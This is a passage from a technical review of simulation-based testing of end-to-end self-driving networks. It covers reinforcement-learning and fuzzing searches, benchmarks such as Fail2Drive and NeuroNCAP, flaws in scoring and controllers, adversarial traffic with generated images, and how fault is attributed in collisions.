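| Crossing without traffic lights | 91 | 100 |
| Lane change | 64 | 75 |

After retraining, LBC succeeded in 75% to 100% of the scenarios it had previously failed. Imitation alone would hardly explain this improvement, because the retrained network succeeded more often than its teacher in every row. Many of the original failures may have depended on exact timing, like the one that occurred at 3 metres per second but not at 2 or 4. Almost any change to LBC's driving would make some of those failures disappear and create others elsewhere. Retraining LBC on ordinary drives for comparison, then running a new search against the retrained network, would show how much of the improvement is real.

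### MORLOT: changing the scenario during the drive

AutoFuzz fixes a scenario's parameters in advance. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduces MORLOT, a tool that instead uses reinforcement learning to change the scenario while the tested car drives. MORLOT tested the 2021 version of TransFuser, which uses a front camera and a LiDAR, on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn in CARLA. At each time step, of which a drive could include up to 2,500, MORLOT could make one small change, such as pressing the accelerator of the vehicle ahead slightly harder, turning a pedestrian or thickening the fog.

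MORLOT tried to make TransFuser violate six requirements: stay in lane, avoid the vehicle ahead, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects, arrive in time, and obey traffic lights. For each requirement, it kept a table with a value Q(s, a) for every action a it had tried in a situation s. This value estimates the total future reward, and Q-learning updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

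Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Ul Haq and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.01 and the weight on future rewards, γ, to 0.9. The reward was generally one divided by the remaining distance to a violation, and one million when a violation occurred. Suppose braking the vehicle ahead has a value of 5 and earns a reward of 10, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 20. The value of braking then rises to 5 + 0.01 × (10 + 0.9 × 20 − 5), or 5.23.

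The best action may differ between the six tables. MORLOT follows the table for the unviolated requirement that had the highest reward at the last step, since that requirement seems closest to being violated. It therefore divides its time between requirements without giving each a fixed share.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran MORLOT ten times on each road, for four hours per run. TransFuser hit the vehicle ahead in 22 of these 30 runs, and in none of the runs that used random search or either of two genetic algorithms. No method made it hit a fixed object. The whole experiment took more than 600 hours of computing.

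### A software setting that hid collisions

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs per road and found that MORLOT's advantage over random search came from a software setting for counting collisions. CARLA's collision sensors often registered a crash while the measured distance between the objects was still slightly above zero. MORLOT used the sensors, but random search by default counted a crash only when the distance reached zero. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

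| Road | MORLOT | Random search, distances only | Random search, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

When MORLOT and random search used the same collision detection, their results were statistically indistinguishable. The same fault may have affected the two genetic algorithms in the original study, since they also recorded no collisions with the vehicle ahead, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun them.

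They found two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. It described each situation by 19 numbers, most of them continuous, so it almost never met the same situation twice and could not reuse what it had stored in its tables. Once it had found violations of the easier requirements, it also spent much of its time trying to make TransFuser hit fixed objects. TransFuser regularly passed close to these objects, which kept the reward high, but almost never hit them.

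Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a neural network that can generalise between similar situations, and rewarded only collisions with the vehicle ahead. This version caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn, where it learned to earn a steady reward by keeping the vehicle ahead close to TransFuser without causing a crash.

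The collisions were much alike. The vehicle ahead stopped or hit an obstacle and stayed partly in TransFuser's lane, and TransFuser ran into it. Failing to get past a partly blocked lane is a serious weakness, but a search could turn up hundreds of collisions that all result from it.

### Foresee: searching near risky moments

Most of a drive is uneventful, and both AutoFuzz and MORLOT simulate all of it. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe Foresee, which takes a drive without a crash, finds the moments when a crash was close, and tests variations of only those few seconds. They tested InterFuser and TransFuser on 120 CARLA routes. InterFuser already failed on 17 routes and TransFuser on 9, so Foresee started from the remaining 103 and 111. It works as follows:

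1. Record a complete drive, including the positions and speeds of all road users.
2. List the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the tested car and the pedestrians that came within 50 metres, and check whether their paths crossed the car's.
3. For those whose paths did not cross, slightly alter the car's speed and rate of turning in a calculation, and check whether it would have passed within 2 metres of them.
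4. Rank the risky moments and select up to four per drive.
5. Cut out a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each moment and rebuild the scene in the simulator.
6. Run four variations of each clip, changing the nearest road user. Foresee can swap it for a different model of the same kind, such as a faster car, or give it a random steering angle.

The forecast in steps 2 to 4 uses only recorded movements, so it needs no extra simulation and no access to the network. Naziri and Stocco compared it with choosing clips at random and with SelfOracle, an earlier tool that flags camera images unlike those it trained on. The table shows the collisions found with 10-second clips, averaged over three repetitions.

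| Method for choosing clips | InterFuser (1,116 tests) | TransFuser (695 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 |

On InterFuser, Foresee found almost three times as many collisions as random selection. On TransFuser, it found only 37% more, an effect size that Naziri and Stocco describe as very small. They report a 34% failure rate for Foresee on InterFuser, calculated by dividing the number of collisions by the number of risky moments. Each moment had about four tests, so the failure rate per test was 8.4%.

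Ranking moments only by who came near the car worked much worse on InterFuser, finding 30 collisions. On TransFuser, it found 34, more than the full forecast, but this required testing 384 moments instead of 179.

### Testing every second of every drive

Naziri and Stocco also ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser to estimate how many collisions Foresee had missed. The search treated every second of every drive as a risky moment and tested variations around each one. Running it with both clip lengths and three repetitions took about 43 days.

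| | Foresee, 6 s | Exhaustive, 6 s | Foresee, 10 s | Exhaustive, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 73 | 271 | 94 | 233 |
| Hours | 4.7 | 64 | 6.4 | 66.5 |
| Collisions per hour | 15.5 | 4.2 | 14.6 | 3.5 |

With 10-second clips, Foresee found 40% as many collisions in about a tenth of the time. The hours the paper reports are hard to reconcile with its total of 43 days, because three repetitions of both exhaustive searches would take about 16 days. The ratio between the methods' running times is therefore more reliable than the absolute times.

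The 40% may also understate the share of distinct dangerous situations that Foresee found. Neighbouring clips in the exhaustive search start one second apart, so one near miss can appear in as many as ten clips and produce a collision in each, whereas Foresee tests at most four moments per drive. If most of the 233 collisions were repeats, Foresee's share of the distinct situations could be well over 40%. Grouping the collisions by the road users involved would show how many were repeats.

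### What Foresee adds to DriveFuzz

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuzzer that varies a drive's start and destination, the weather, and other vehicles and pedestrians, and adds invisible slippery patches to the road. Its oracle reports collisions, traffic offences and cars that get stuck. If a drive ends without any of these, the fuzzer computes a driving-quality score from signs of recklessness such as hard acceleration, and uses it as the fitness function for the next scenarios. Kim and colleagues found 30 new faults in the driving systems Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent, neither of which is an end-to-end network, and three in CARLA itself.

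Naziri and Stocco applied DriveFuzz to InterFuser and TransFuser for two rounds. After each round, they ran Foresee on the routes where DriveFuzz had found no failure.

| Failures found | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| On the original routes | 17 | 9 |
| By DriveFuzz | 33 | 37 |
| By Foresee on the remaining routes | 31 | 17 |
| Total | 81 | 63 |

Foresee nearly doubled the number of failures DriveFuzz found for InterFuser and raised it by 46% for TransFuser. A tester using only DriveFuzz would have recorded the routes with these additional failures as passed.

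But DriveFuzz improves its scenarios from one round to the next, and two rounds give it little chance to do so. It found 15 of its 33 InterFuser failures in the second round, on routes where the first round had found none, so a third round might have found some of the failures credited to Foresee. A fairer comparison would give DriveFuzz as much computing time as Foresee used.

A bigger question is how many of Foresee's collisions the tested car could have avoided. The method draws the steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, hard left to hard right, although Naziri and Stocco describe the steering changes as slight. A car in the next lane that suddenly turns hard towards the tested car may leave it no time to react, and the most common failures were collisions with the side of another vehicle. The sanity checks only prevent vehicles from overlapping at the start of a clip,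 and nobody tested whether a competent driver could have avoided the collisions.

Rebuilding the scene may cause some collisions too. The paper lists each road user's location, direction and model among the things Foresee restores, but not its speed. Running the clips unvaried would show how many collisions rebuilding alone causes. Naziri and Stocco ran unvaried clips in heavy rain and fog and recorded 46 collisions in 776 tests, but they didn't run the same clips in clear weather, so they cannot attribute the collisions to the weather.

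Repeating the main experiment in four other simulated towns produced another 176 collisions for InterFuser and 115 for TransFuser. TransFuser's collision rate ranged from 1 in 143 tests in one town to 68 in 407 in another, so a failure count from one map is a poor predictor of the count on another.

In the exhaustive search, a classifier that used time-to-collision, distance and relative speed recognised 64% to 86% of the failures in four of the five scenario types. But at most 41% of the moments it flagged led to a failure. Searches often use these quantities as fitness functions, but here they were only a rough guide to failure.

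### Fail2Drive: pairs of ordinary and altered routes

A search can only find failures within the parameters it varies. Foresee replaces a car with another car, so it will never put an animal on the road. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built such unfamiliar situations by hand for *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses CARLA's standard scenario and the other changes one thing. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an odd angle.

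Gerstenecker and colleagues also checked that the altered routes could be driven, which Foresee does not do. PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based driver that knows every object's true position, successfully completed 95.3% of them. Its rules had been extended to cover the new scenarios, so its score shows that a solution exists, but not that a car could find it from camera images.

The tests covered seven learned models. SimLingo and Orion are built on language models, and TransFuser++ is a successor to TransFuser. PlanT 2.0 is a planner that receives true object positions instead of sensor data.

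| Model | Input | Success, ordinary (%) | Success, altered (%) | Driving score, ordinary | Driving score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
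| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 |

The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the ordinary routes. Language models did not reliably help. SimLingo had the largest drop of any model that uses sensors, at 30.6%. Orion had the smallest, at 11.5%, but it succeeded on only half of the ordinary routes. The success rate of PlanT 2.0, which does not use sensors, fell by 31.8%, so better perception alone would not solve the problem.

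The size of the drop depended strongly on what had changed. The next table gives the percentage change in the harmonic mean of success rate and driving score for the four models that did well on ordinary routes.

| Change | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that the car should ignore | +4.1 | −5.9 | −2.2 | −13.7 |
| Something unfamiliar to brake for | −5.6 | −9.0 | −7.8 | −6.2 |
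| Something unfamiliar to steer around | −27.1 | −32.2 | −30.6 | −44.4 |
| A situation that needs unfamiliar behaviour | −46.6 | −64.2 | −43.9 | −59.7 |

TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 had each evidently learned to change lanes in response to a particular object rather than obstacles in general. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the large warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score dropped from 33 to 0, although the rest of the site still blocked the lane. When they left the sign and removed the cones, PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0. With large unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the four models scored between 11 and 23, and in one example the obstacle was plainly visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data.

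The largest drops came from situations such as a fully blocked road, where the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. When the obstacle was a wall, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. With pedestrians walking along the lane, SimLingo crashed in 87% of drives. Its text output often described a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead.

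The pairs are less well matched in this last group. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the ordinary route has no obstacle. Part of the drop would therefore remain even for a model trained on such obstacles, because these routes are harder than an empty road. The construction-site pairs are better evidence of shortcuts, since both routes require the same manoeuvre. Each result also rests on few routes, because the 100 pairs are divided among 17 kinds of scenario, and the wall appeared in only five pairs.

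### How scoring rules hide or create failures

The models looked more robust by driving score than by success rate. Across the seven models, the driving score fell by an average of 8.6% and the success rate by 22.8%. A car that hits one vehicle but finishes its route still gets a driving score of 60.

A simulator's scoring rule can also create failures. When Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, the share of drives in which SimLingo committed a stop-sign infraction rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still stopped for the signs, but CARLA penalised it for stopping further from the line than before.

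The study of Bench2Drive by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues shows how test software can hide a driving network's errors or cause crashes itself. Bench2Drive's default controller computes one steering angle towards the path that the network planned and another towards the next point on the route. It uses the route angle when that angle is smaller or the car is far off its line. In some scenarios, the route angle replaced the network's steering in more than half of all frames. If the network is drifting out of its lane, the controller brings the car back and hides the error. If the network is swerving around an obstacle, the controller may steer the car back towards it and cause a crash that the network was steering to avoid.

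The earlier comparison showed that UniAD's score depended heavily on this controller, while VAD's did not. Both also scored lower because the route information in the test differed from that in training. The next route point was typically 5 metres ahead of the car in training. In UniAD's test it was typically 65 metres ahead, and in 14% of frames it was behind the car. With the controller's override switched off, moving the points back to the training distance raised UniAD's driving score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. Some of their apparent driving errors therefore came from instructions unlike any they had trained on. These scores come from ten routes, so a single crash has a large effect on them.

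Fail2Drive follows Bench2Drive's scoring protocol and uses Bench2Drive's version of UniAD. If it also kept the default controller, UniAD's results on Fail2Drive may partly reflect the controller. SimLingo and Orion use their own controllers, so this problem does not affect them.

Bench2Drive's comfort score contained several programming errors. It compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made them look 57 times too large, and it assumed half the true frame rate. As a result, almost any movement counted as uncomfortable, while a stationary car passed for every second it stood still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort per stretch of road instead of per second. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still fell from 0.97 to 0.06.

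The correction also changed the ranking. VAD had the best original comfort score, 46, and the planner SparseDriveV2 had the worst, 8. After the correction, SparseDriveV2 scored 50 and VAD 37. Models with high driving scores had also tended to have low original comfort scores, but that link disappeared when the researchers compared models at the same speed. A fuzzer that used the original comfort score as its fitness function would have avoided scenarios in which the car gets stuck, because they would have scored as comfortable driving.

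## Adversarial traffic with generated camera images for UniAD and VAD

UniAD and VAD were trained on camera images of real streets. If they crash when tested on game-engine images, the cause may be poor planning or unfamiliar graphics. Bench2Drive addresses this by retraining the planners on simulator images, but it then tests different networks from the originals. Newer tests keep the original weights and produce realistic camera views as the car moves, either by generating the images or by reconstructing a recorded street in 3D. They then put another vehicle on a collision course with the car.

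### Choosing a path for the hostile car

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) connects a traffic simulator, MetaDrive, to an image generator. MetaDrive replays short segments of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and passes the positions of the lanes and road users to the generator, which draws the view from each of the car's cameras. UniAD or VAD plans a path from these images, MetaDrive moves the car along it, and the cycle repeats twice per simulated second.

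Each segment runs twice:

1. In the first run, all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and the platform records the path that the tested car takes.
2. A forecasting network called DenseTNT, trained on real traffic, predicts 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle and gives each a probability.
3. The platform scores these paths against the tested car's recorded path and selects the one with the highest score.
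4. In the second run, the nearby vehicle follows the selected path while the planner drives again.

The score of a path is

p · c^w₁ · exp(−w₂ · J), with c = γ^(t − 1)

where p is the path's probability, t is the time step at which it would first hit the tested car, and J measures how abruptly the vehicle's acceleration changes. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both weights are 1. A fairly likely lane change (p = 0.3, J = 0.2) that hits the car at step 11 scores 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.82, or 0.086. A violent swerve (p = 0.1, J = 0.5) that hits it at step 3 scores 0.049. The platform picks the lane change, which is the more realistic threat.

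This search is much smaller than the evolutionary searches over CARLA scenarios, because it ranks 32 candidates by calculation and simulates only one. This matters because generating camera images is slow. The method is black-box, since it uses only the path that the planner drove. But the hostile car doesn't adapt during the second run. If the planner happens to drive a little faster this time, the hostile car may miss it, and the segment counts as a success even though the planner did nothing to avoid a collision.

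### Flow matching

The image generator uses flow matching, like Zeng and colleagues' attack on TransFuser. Its network learns to move noise towards a picture in a straight line. Let x₀ be noise and x₁ a real photograph. At a time t between 0 and 1, the blend of the two is

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The network receives the blend and the time and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀, with the mean squared error as its loss. To generate a picture, the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small step in the predicted direction. If a pixel starts at −0.4 and the network keeps predicting +1, ten steps of 0.1 take it to 0.6. In practice, the prediction changes from step to step because many photographs are compatible with the same noisy blend. A single large step would give a blurred average of those photographs.

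Geng and colleagues generated images in 10 steps, fewer than usually needed by the diffusion models that others have used to alter the weather in driving images. Their images scored 12.9 on FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Two diffusion-based generators scored 13.4 and 14.2 with 20 steps. Halving the steps cut the time for one complete drawing from 2.4 to 1.5 seconds.

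DeepRoad's GAN had an easier task because it translated existing photographs into different weather. When a planner steers the vehicle, no photograph of the next view exists, and the generator must draw every car exactly where the simulator has put it, in all camera views at once. Geng and colleagues' generator therefore receives the outlines of road users and lane lines projected into each view, along with the previous frame and a text description of the weather and time of day. They built it on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that already accepts such inputs through standard add-ons. Flow matching also has a fixed training target, whereas a GAN's generator trains against a discriminator that keeps changing, which can make training unstable. GANs such as Baresi and colleagues' CycleGANs are still much faster. Geng and colleagues compared their generator only with diffusion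 models, so their results do not show how well a GAN would have performed.

### UniAD and VAD with and without the hostile car

The experiment covered 500 traffic segments. The score for each moment is a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort, multiplied by two conditions, avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface. The driving score is the average of these scores over the segment, multiplied by the share of the route the car completed.

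| | UniAD, ordinary traffic | UniAD, hostile car | VAD, ordinary traffic | VAD, hostile car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |
| Share of route completed | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

In ordinary traffic, both planners completed more than 80% of the segments, though their driving scores were only 0.68 for UniAD and 0.62 for VAD. With the hostile car, they completed about 40%, and their driving scores fell by nearly half. They stayed on the drivable surface as reliably as before, so the additional failures were collisions. UniAD no longer had a clear lead over VAD, since a difference of one percentage point in 500 segments could easily be due to chance.

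Geng and colleagues list cut-ins, sudden braking by the car in front, conflicts at junctions and rapid merges among the situations that arose. In the example they show in detail, UniAD began to move aside but still crashed, while VAD took no evasive action. They did not run a reference driver that knew every vehicle's true position, so it is unclear how many of the 500 segments a good driver would have completed.

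### NeuroNCAP: staged collisions in rebuilt scenes

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) rebuilt recorded streets instead of generating new ones. Their renderer, a neural radiance field (NeRF), learns the shape and colours of a scene from its recording and can then draw it from nearby positions where no camera had been. They chose 14 scenes from nuScenes, removed all other moving vehicles and placed one vehicle on a collision course with the self-driving car. The two would crash after about four seconds if neither changed its speed or steering.

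The tests follow those of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. In stationary tests, a car stands in the lane. In frontal tests, an oncoming car has drifted into the lane, and in side tests, a car crosses from the left or right. Each scenario runs 100 times with small changes to the other car's position, direction and speed. A run without a collision scores 5 points. A run with one scores

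4 · max(0, 1 − impact speed / speed of impact without any reaction)

If the cars would have met at 10 metres per second and braking reduces this to 4, the run scores 2.4.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how planners handle turns, cites NeuroNCAP's collision rates as 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD. In the original results, these two figures describe different things. UniAD normally corrects its planned path to avoid predicted obstacles. VAD has no such step, but Ljungbergh and colleagues added one so they could test both planners with and without it. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

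| Planner | Correction | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Switched off | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD, as released | On | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, as released | None | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD | Added | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Simple braking rule | None | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |

The 89% collision rate for UniAD comes from runs with its correction switched off. As released, UniAD collided in 69% of runs and VAD in 93%. UniAD therefore looks much safer if each planner runs as released, but VAD looks much safer if both use the correction. The correction could also cause crashes. It moved each point of the path separately, and in some runs it pushed points to the wrong side of the other car, so the tested car steered into that car and accelerated just before impact.

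The braking rule in the last row used UniAD's own detections and braked for any detected object within two seconds of travel in a strip four metres wide. With this rule, the car hit far fewer stationary cars than it did with UniAD without its correction, so UniAD must have detected most of those cars and planned a path through them anyway. The car still hit every crossing car, and it hit every oncoming car because braking alone cannot prevent a frontal collision.

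### Newer planners on NeuroNCAP

Two recent studies tested newer planners with NeuroNCAP and tried to improve them using generated examples of dangerous traffic. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) took ordinary nuScenes recordings, moved one vehicle onto a collision course and computed an escape path for the tested car. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) optimised each attack against the planner they wanted to improve.

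| Planner | Study | Collisions before extra training (%) | Collisions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7 | 28.2 |
| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 28.0 | 12.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 37.5 | 19.2 |

Theocharous and colleagues' result for UniAD is close to the 68.7% that Ljungbergh and colleagues had measured for the released version. But Theocharous and colleagues and Seyam and colleagues report very different results for SparseDrive before any extra training. The gap is widest in the stationary tests, where Theocharous and colleagues report collisions in 56.3% of runs. Seyam and colleagues report an average score of 4.935, which means that at most 6.5% of their runs ended in a collision, because each collision lowers a run's score by at least one point. Neither paper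 explains the discrepancy. A difference in how the studies processed the planned paths could be large enough to explain it, given the correction step's effect on VAD. Collision rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing planners across studies, and the improvement measured within each study is more reliable.

Even so, Theocharous and colleagues' 28.2% is probably somewhat optimistic. SparseDrive drove best after two rounds of extra training and worse after more, and they reported the version from the second round. If they chose that version using NeuroNCAP results, the benchmark was no longer an independent test.

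Optimising an attack on a camera-based planner would normally require rendering new images at every step. Seyam and colleagues' white-box attack avoids this by using a copy of the planning part of the network, with a small adapter that feeds it true positions instead of images. They used the copy's gradient to steer the hostile car towards a collision and rendered only the 50 finished scenes. In those scenes, the unmodified SparseDrive planner hit the hostile car 32 times and the unmodified DiffusionDrive planner hit it 26 times.

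The failures were partly specific to each planner. Training on scenes made against SparseDrive lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate only to 30.8%, compared with 19.2% for scenes made against DiffusionDrive itself. The difference was smaller for SparseDrive, whose collision rate was 15.7% after training on DiffusionDrive's scenes and 12.2% after training on its own. Altered images also transferred poorly between steering networks, but SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive shared at least some weaknesses.

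### Who is at fault when the other car cannot react

As in DriveE2E, replayed cars cannot brake for the tested car, so the replay itself causes some collisions. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its test platform rebuilds nuScenes scenes from many small coloured blobs, called 3D Gaussians, and renders camera images and LiDAR data. It can replay the other vehicles or let them react.

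In one example, UniAD drove more slowly than the human driver had, and the replayed car behind ran into it after 5.75 seconds. When that car could react, it braked, and the drive continued to the time limit.

The reactive vehicles use a standard car-following formula:

acceleration = 2 · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s/g)²]

Here v is the follower's speed, v₀ its desired speed, g the gap in metres and s the desired gap. The desired gap is 2.5 metres, plus the distance travelled in 1.2 seconds, plus an allowance for closing speed. Suppose the follower is driving at its desired speed of 10 metres per second, and the tested car 20 metres ahead slows to 7. The desired gap becomes 20.6 metres, so the follower brakes at 2.1 metres per second squared. A replayed car would not brake, and would hit the tested car in less than seven seconds.

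Li and colleagues ran four planners in 55 scenes, with three slightly different starts in each. They counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table shows how many drives had each kind of collision. UniAD and VAD each had 165 drives, and the four planners together had 656.

| Planner | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, reactive traffic | Not at fault, replayed traffic | Not at fault, reactive traffic |
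|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All four planners | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the tested car's fault. Of these, 98% were rear-end collisions, and hard braking by the tested car preceded only 6% of them. An oracle that ignores fault can reverse a comparison. When at-fault and not-at-fault collisions are added together (counting a drive with both kinds twice), UniAD has a higher total than VAD in replayed traffic (78 versus 70) but a lower one in reactive traffic (29 versus 46).

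Li and colleagues also state that replay undercounts the collisions that the tested car causes. The evidence for this is weaker, because the increase from 113 to 139 is not statistically significant. The reactive mode also adds vehicles where traffic is thin, so there are more vehicles for the tested car to hit.

Reactive traffic also introduces bias, because a following car that always brakes in time will hide a planner's tendency to drive too slowly or stop for no reason, which could cause a crash with an inattentive human driver behind. Li and colleagues did not test whether their vehicles react as real drivers do.

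In the first run of *Driving in Corner Case*, all other vehicles replay their recorded movements. Some of the failures in ordinary traffic (13% of segments for UniAD and 19% for VAD) may therefore have been rear-end collisions like the one in AETHER. Sorting the failures by direction of impact would show how many were. NeuroNCAP largely avoids this problem by leaving only one other moving vehicle in the scene.

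AETHER's simple rule for fault would not always match a court's judgement. In NeuroNCAP's frontal tests, the oncoming driver is in the wrong lane, but the tested car would be at fault under the rule if it was moving. A manufacturer still has reason to care about such a crash if its car could have steered clear.

### Which crashes were avoidable

Geng and colleagues' scoring keeps the hostile car's path plausible but does not account for whether the tested car can escape. It also gives higher scores to earlier collisions, which leave less time to react. The fall in completed segments from more than 80% to about 40% therefore includes both planning failures and an unknown number of unavoidable crashes.

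Seyam and colleagues ran this kind of check when generating training scenes. They held the hostile car's path fixed, allowed a reaction time of one second, and searched for a drivable path that stayed on the road and at least four metres from the hostile car. They found none for 15% of the attacks and discarded those. The search used the hostile car's future path, which a driver would not know, so some of the remaining 85% may still have been unavoidable in practice. Some of the discarded attacks may have been avoidable, since an escape with less than four metres of clearance would also have prevented the crash.

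NeuroNCAP does not check whether the collisions in its tests can be avoided, but later results set a lower limit on how many can. After extra training, SparseDrive avoided a collision in about 88% of runs, including every stationary test, so at least that share must have been avoidable. UniAD's 35% collision rate in the stationary tests therefore reflects a weakness in its planning. The frontal tests are less certain because they were still the hardest for both of Seyam and colleagues' planners after training.

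A reference driver can show whether a scenario is solvable, provided that it can react to other traffic. HUGSIM, another simulator that rebuilds real scenes, inserts extra vehicles in most of its scenarios. When Gao and colleagues replayed the original human drive there, it scored 0.88 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them, because the recording could not respond to the added cars. On NavSafe-∞, a set of 280 dangerous situations with realistic images, they report that a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81% of cases, so at least that many had a solution. The best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports 29.4% for ReCogDrive, a recent planner built on a vision-language model.

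### Did the images cause the error?

A planner may also crash because the artificial images hide or distort the other car. As one check for this, the table gives each planner's object detection score on artificial images as a percentage of its score on real ones.

| Images | Measured by | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Driving in Corner Case* | Geng and colleagues | 49% | Not measured |
| NeuroNCAP | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 100% | 92% |
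| NeuroNCAP's renderer | Li and colleagues | 33% | 28% |
| AETHER | Li and colleagues | 70% | 84% |

The two measurements of NeuroNCAP's renderer conflict, but they come from different scenes and methods. Ljungbergh and colleagues used a larger version of the renderer and left out pedestrians, which it cannot draw properly. Li and colleagues used the default settings and included pedestrians, which UniAD almost never detected in the rendered images. For vehicles alone, UniAD kept 57% of its detection score. The two teams also defined their detection scores differently, and each was evaluating its own platform, so neither figure is conclusive about the quality of NeuroNCAP's images.

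Geng and colleagues attribute the crash in their detailed example to the hostile car rather than to image quality, because the images look almost real. But UniAD's detection score had fallen by half, so this is hard to accept without further evidence. The comparison with ordinary traffic does not rule out an image problem either. If UniAD often misses cars because of how the generator draws them, this may do little harm until one of those cars is on a collision course. Recording whether UniAD had detected the hostile car before each crash would help separate the two causes.

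Seyam and colleagues found that in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions on NeuroNCAP, the planner had detected the other car in at least half of the relevant frames. With a threshold of 70% of frames, the figure was still 89.3%. Most of these crashes were therefore not simple failures to detect the car. However, distorted images could still have affected the planner's estimates of the car's speed and direction, even when it detected the car.

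Images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. AETHER passes its images through a network that repairs blur and holes, and without this step VAD completed only 10% of its route instead of 42%. The platform marks a moment as trusted only if the car is close enough to the recorded route for the planner to keep at least 90% of its on-route detection score. This means within 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD, with a heading error of at most 10 degrees. In reactive traffic, 76% of UniAD's at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments, but only 51% of VAD's. Poor images could therefore have contributed to nearly half of VAD's at-fault collisions. Trusted images are also imperfect, because both planners detect less in AETHER's images than in real ones even on the recorded route.

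In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by inserting a pedestrian or a parked car into real camera images and changing no other pixels except those in the object's shadow. They placed the object where the car would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later and compared the path planned from the edited images with the path planned from the originals. A standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

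Theodoridis and colleagues tested six newer models, four built on vision-language models and two on video generators. Four of the six, including ReCogDrive, barely reacted to the hazard. Their share of safe plans was at most 5.6 percentage points higher than if they had not responded to it at all. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but even there 62% of its plans were unsafe. Excluding collisions that hard braking could not have prevented hardly changed the improvements. Weak reactions to hazards are therefore not just a product of rendered scenes, although the study did not test UniAD or VAD. It also scored only one four-second plan per image, so a model that failed to brake in that plan might still have braked in the next.

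## Whether errors on recorded images predict failures while driving

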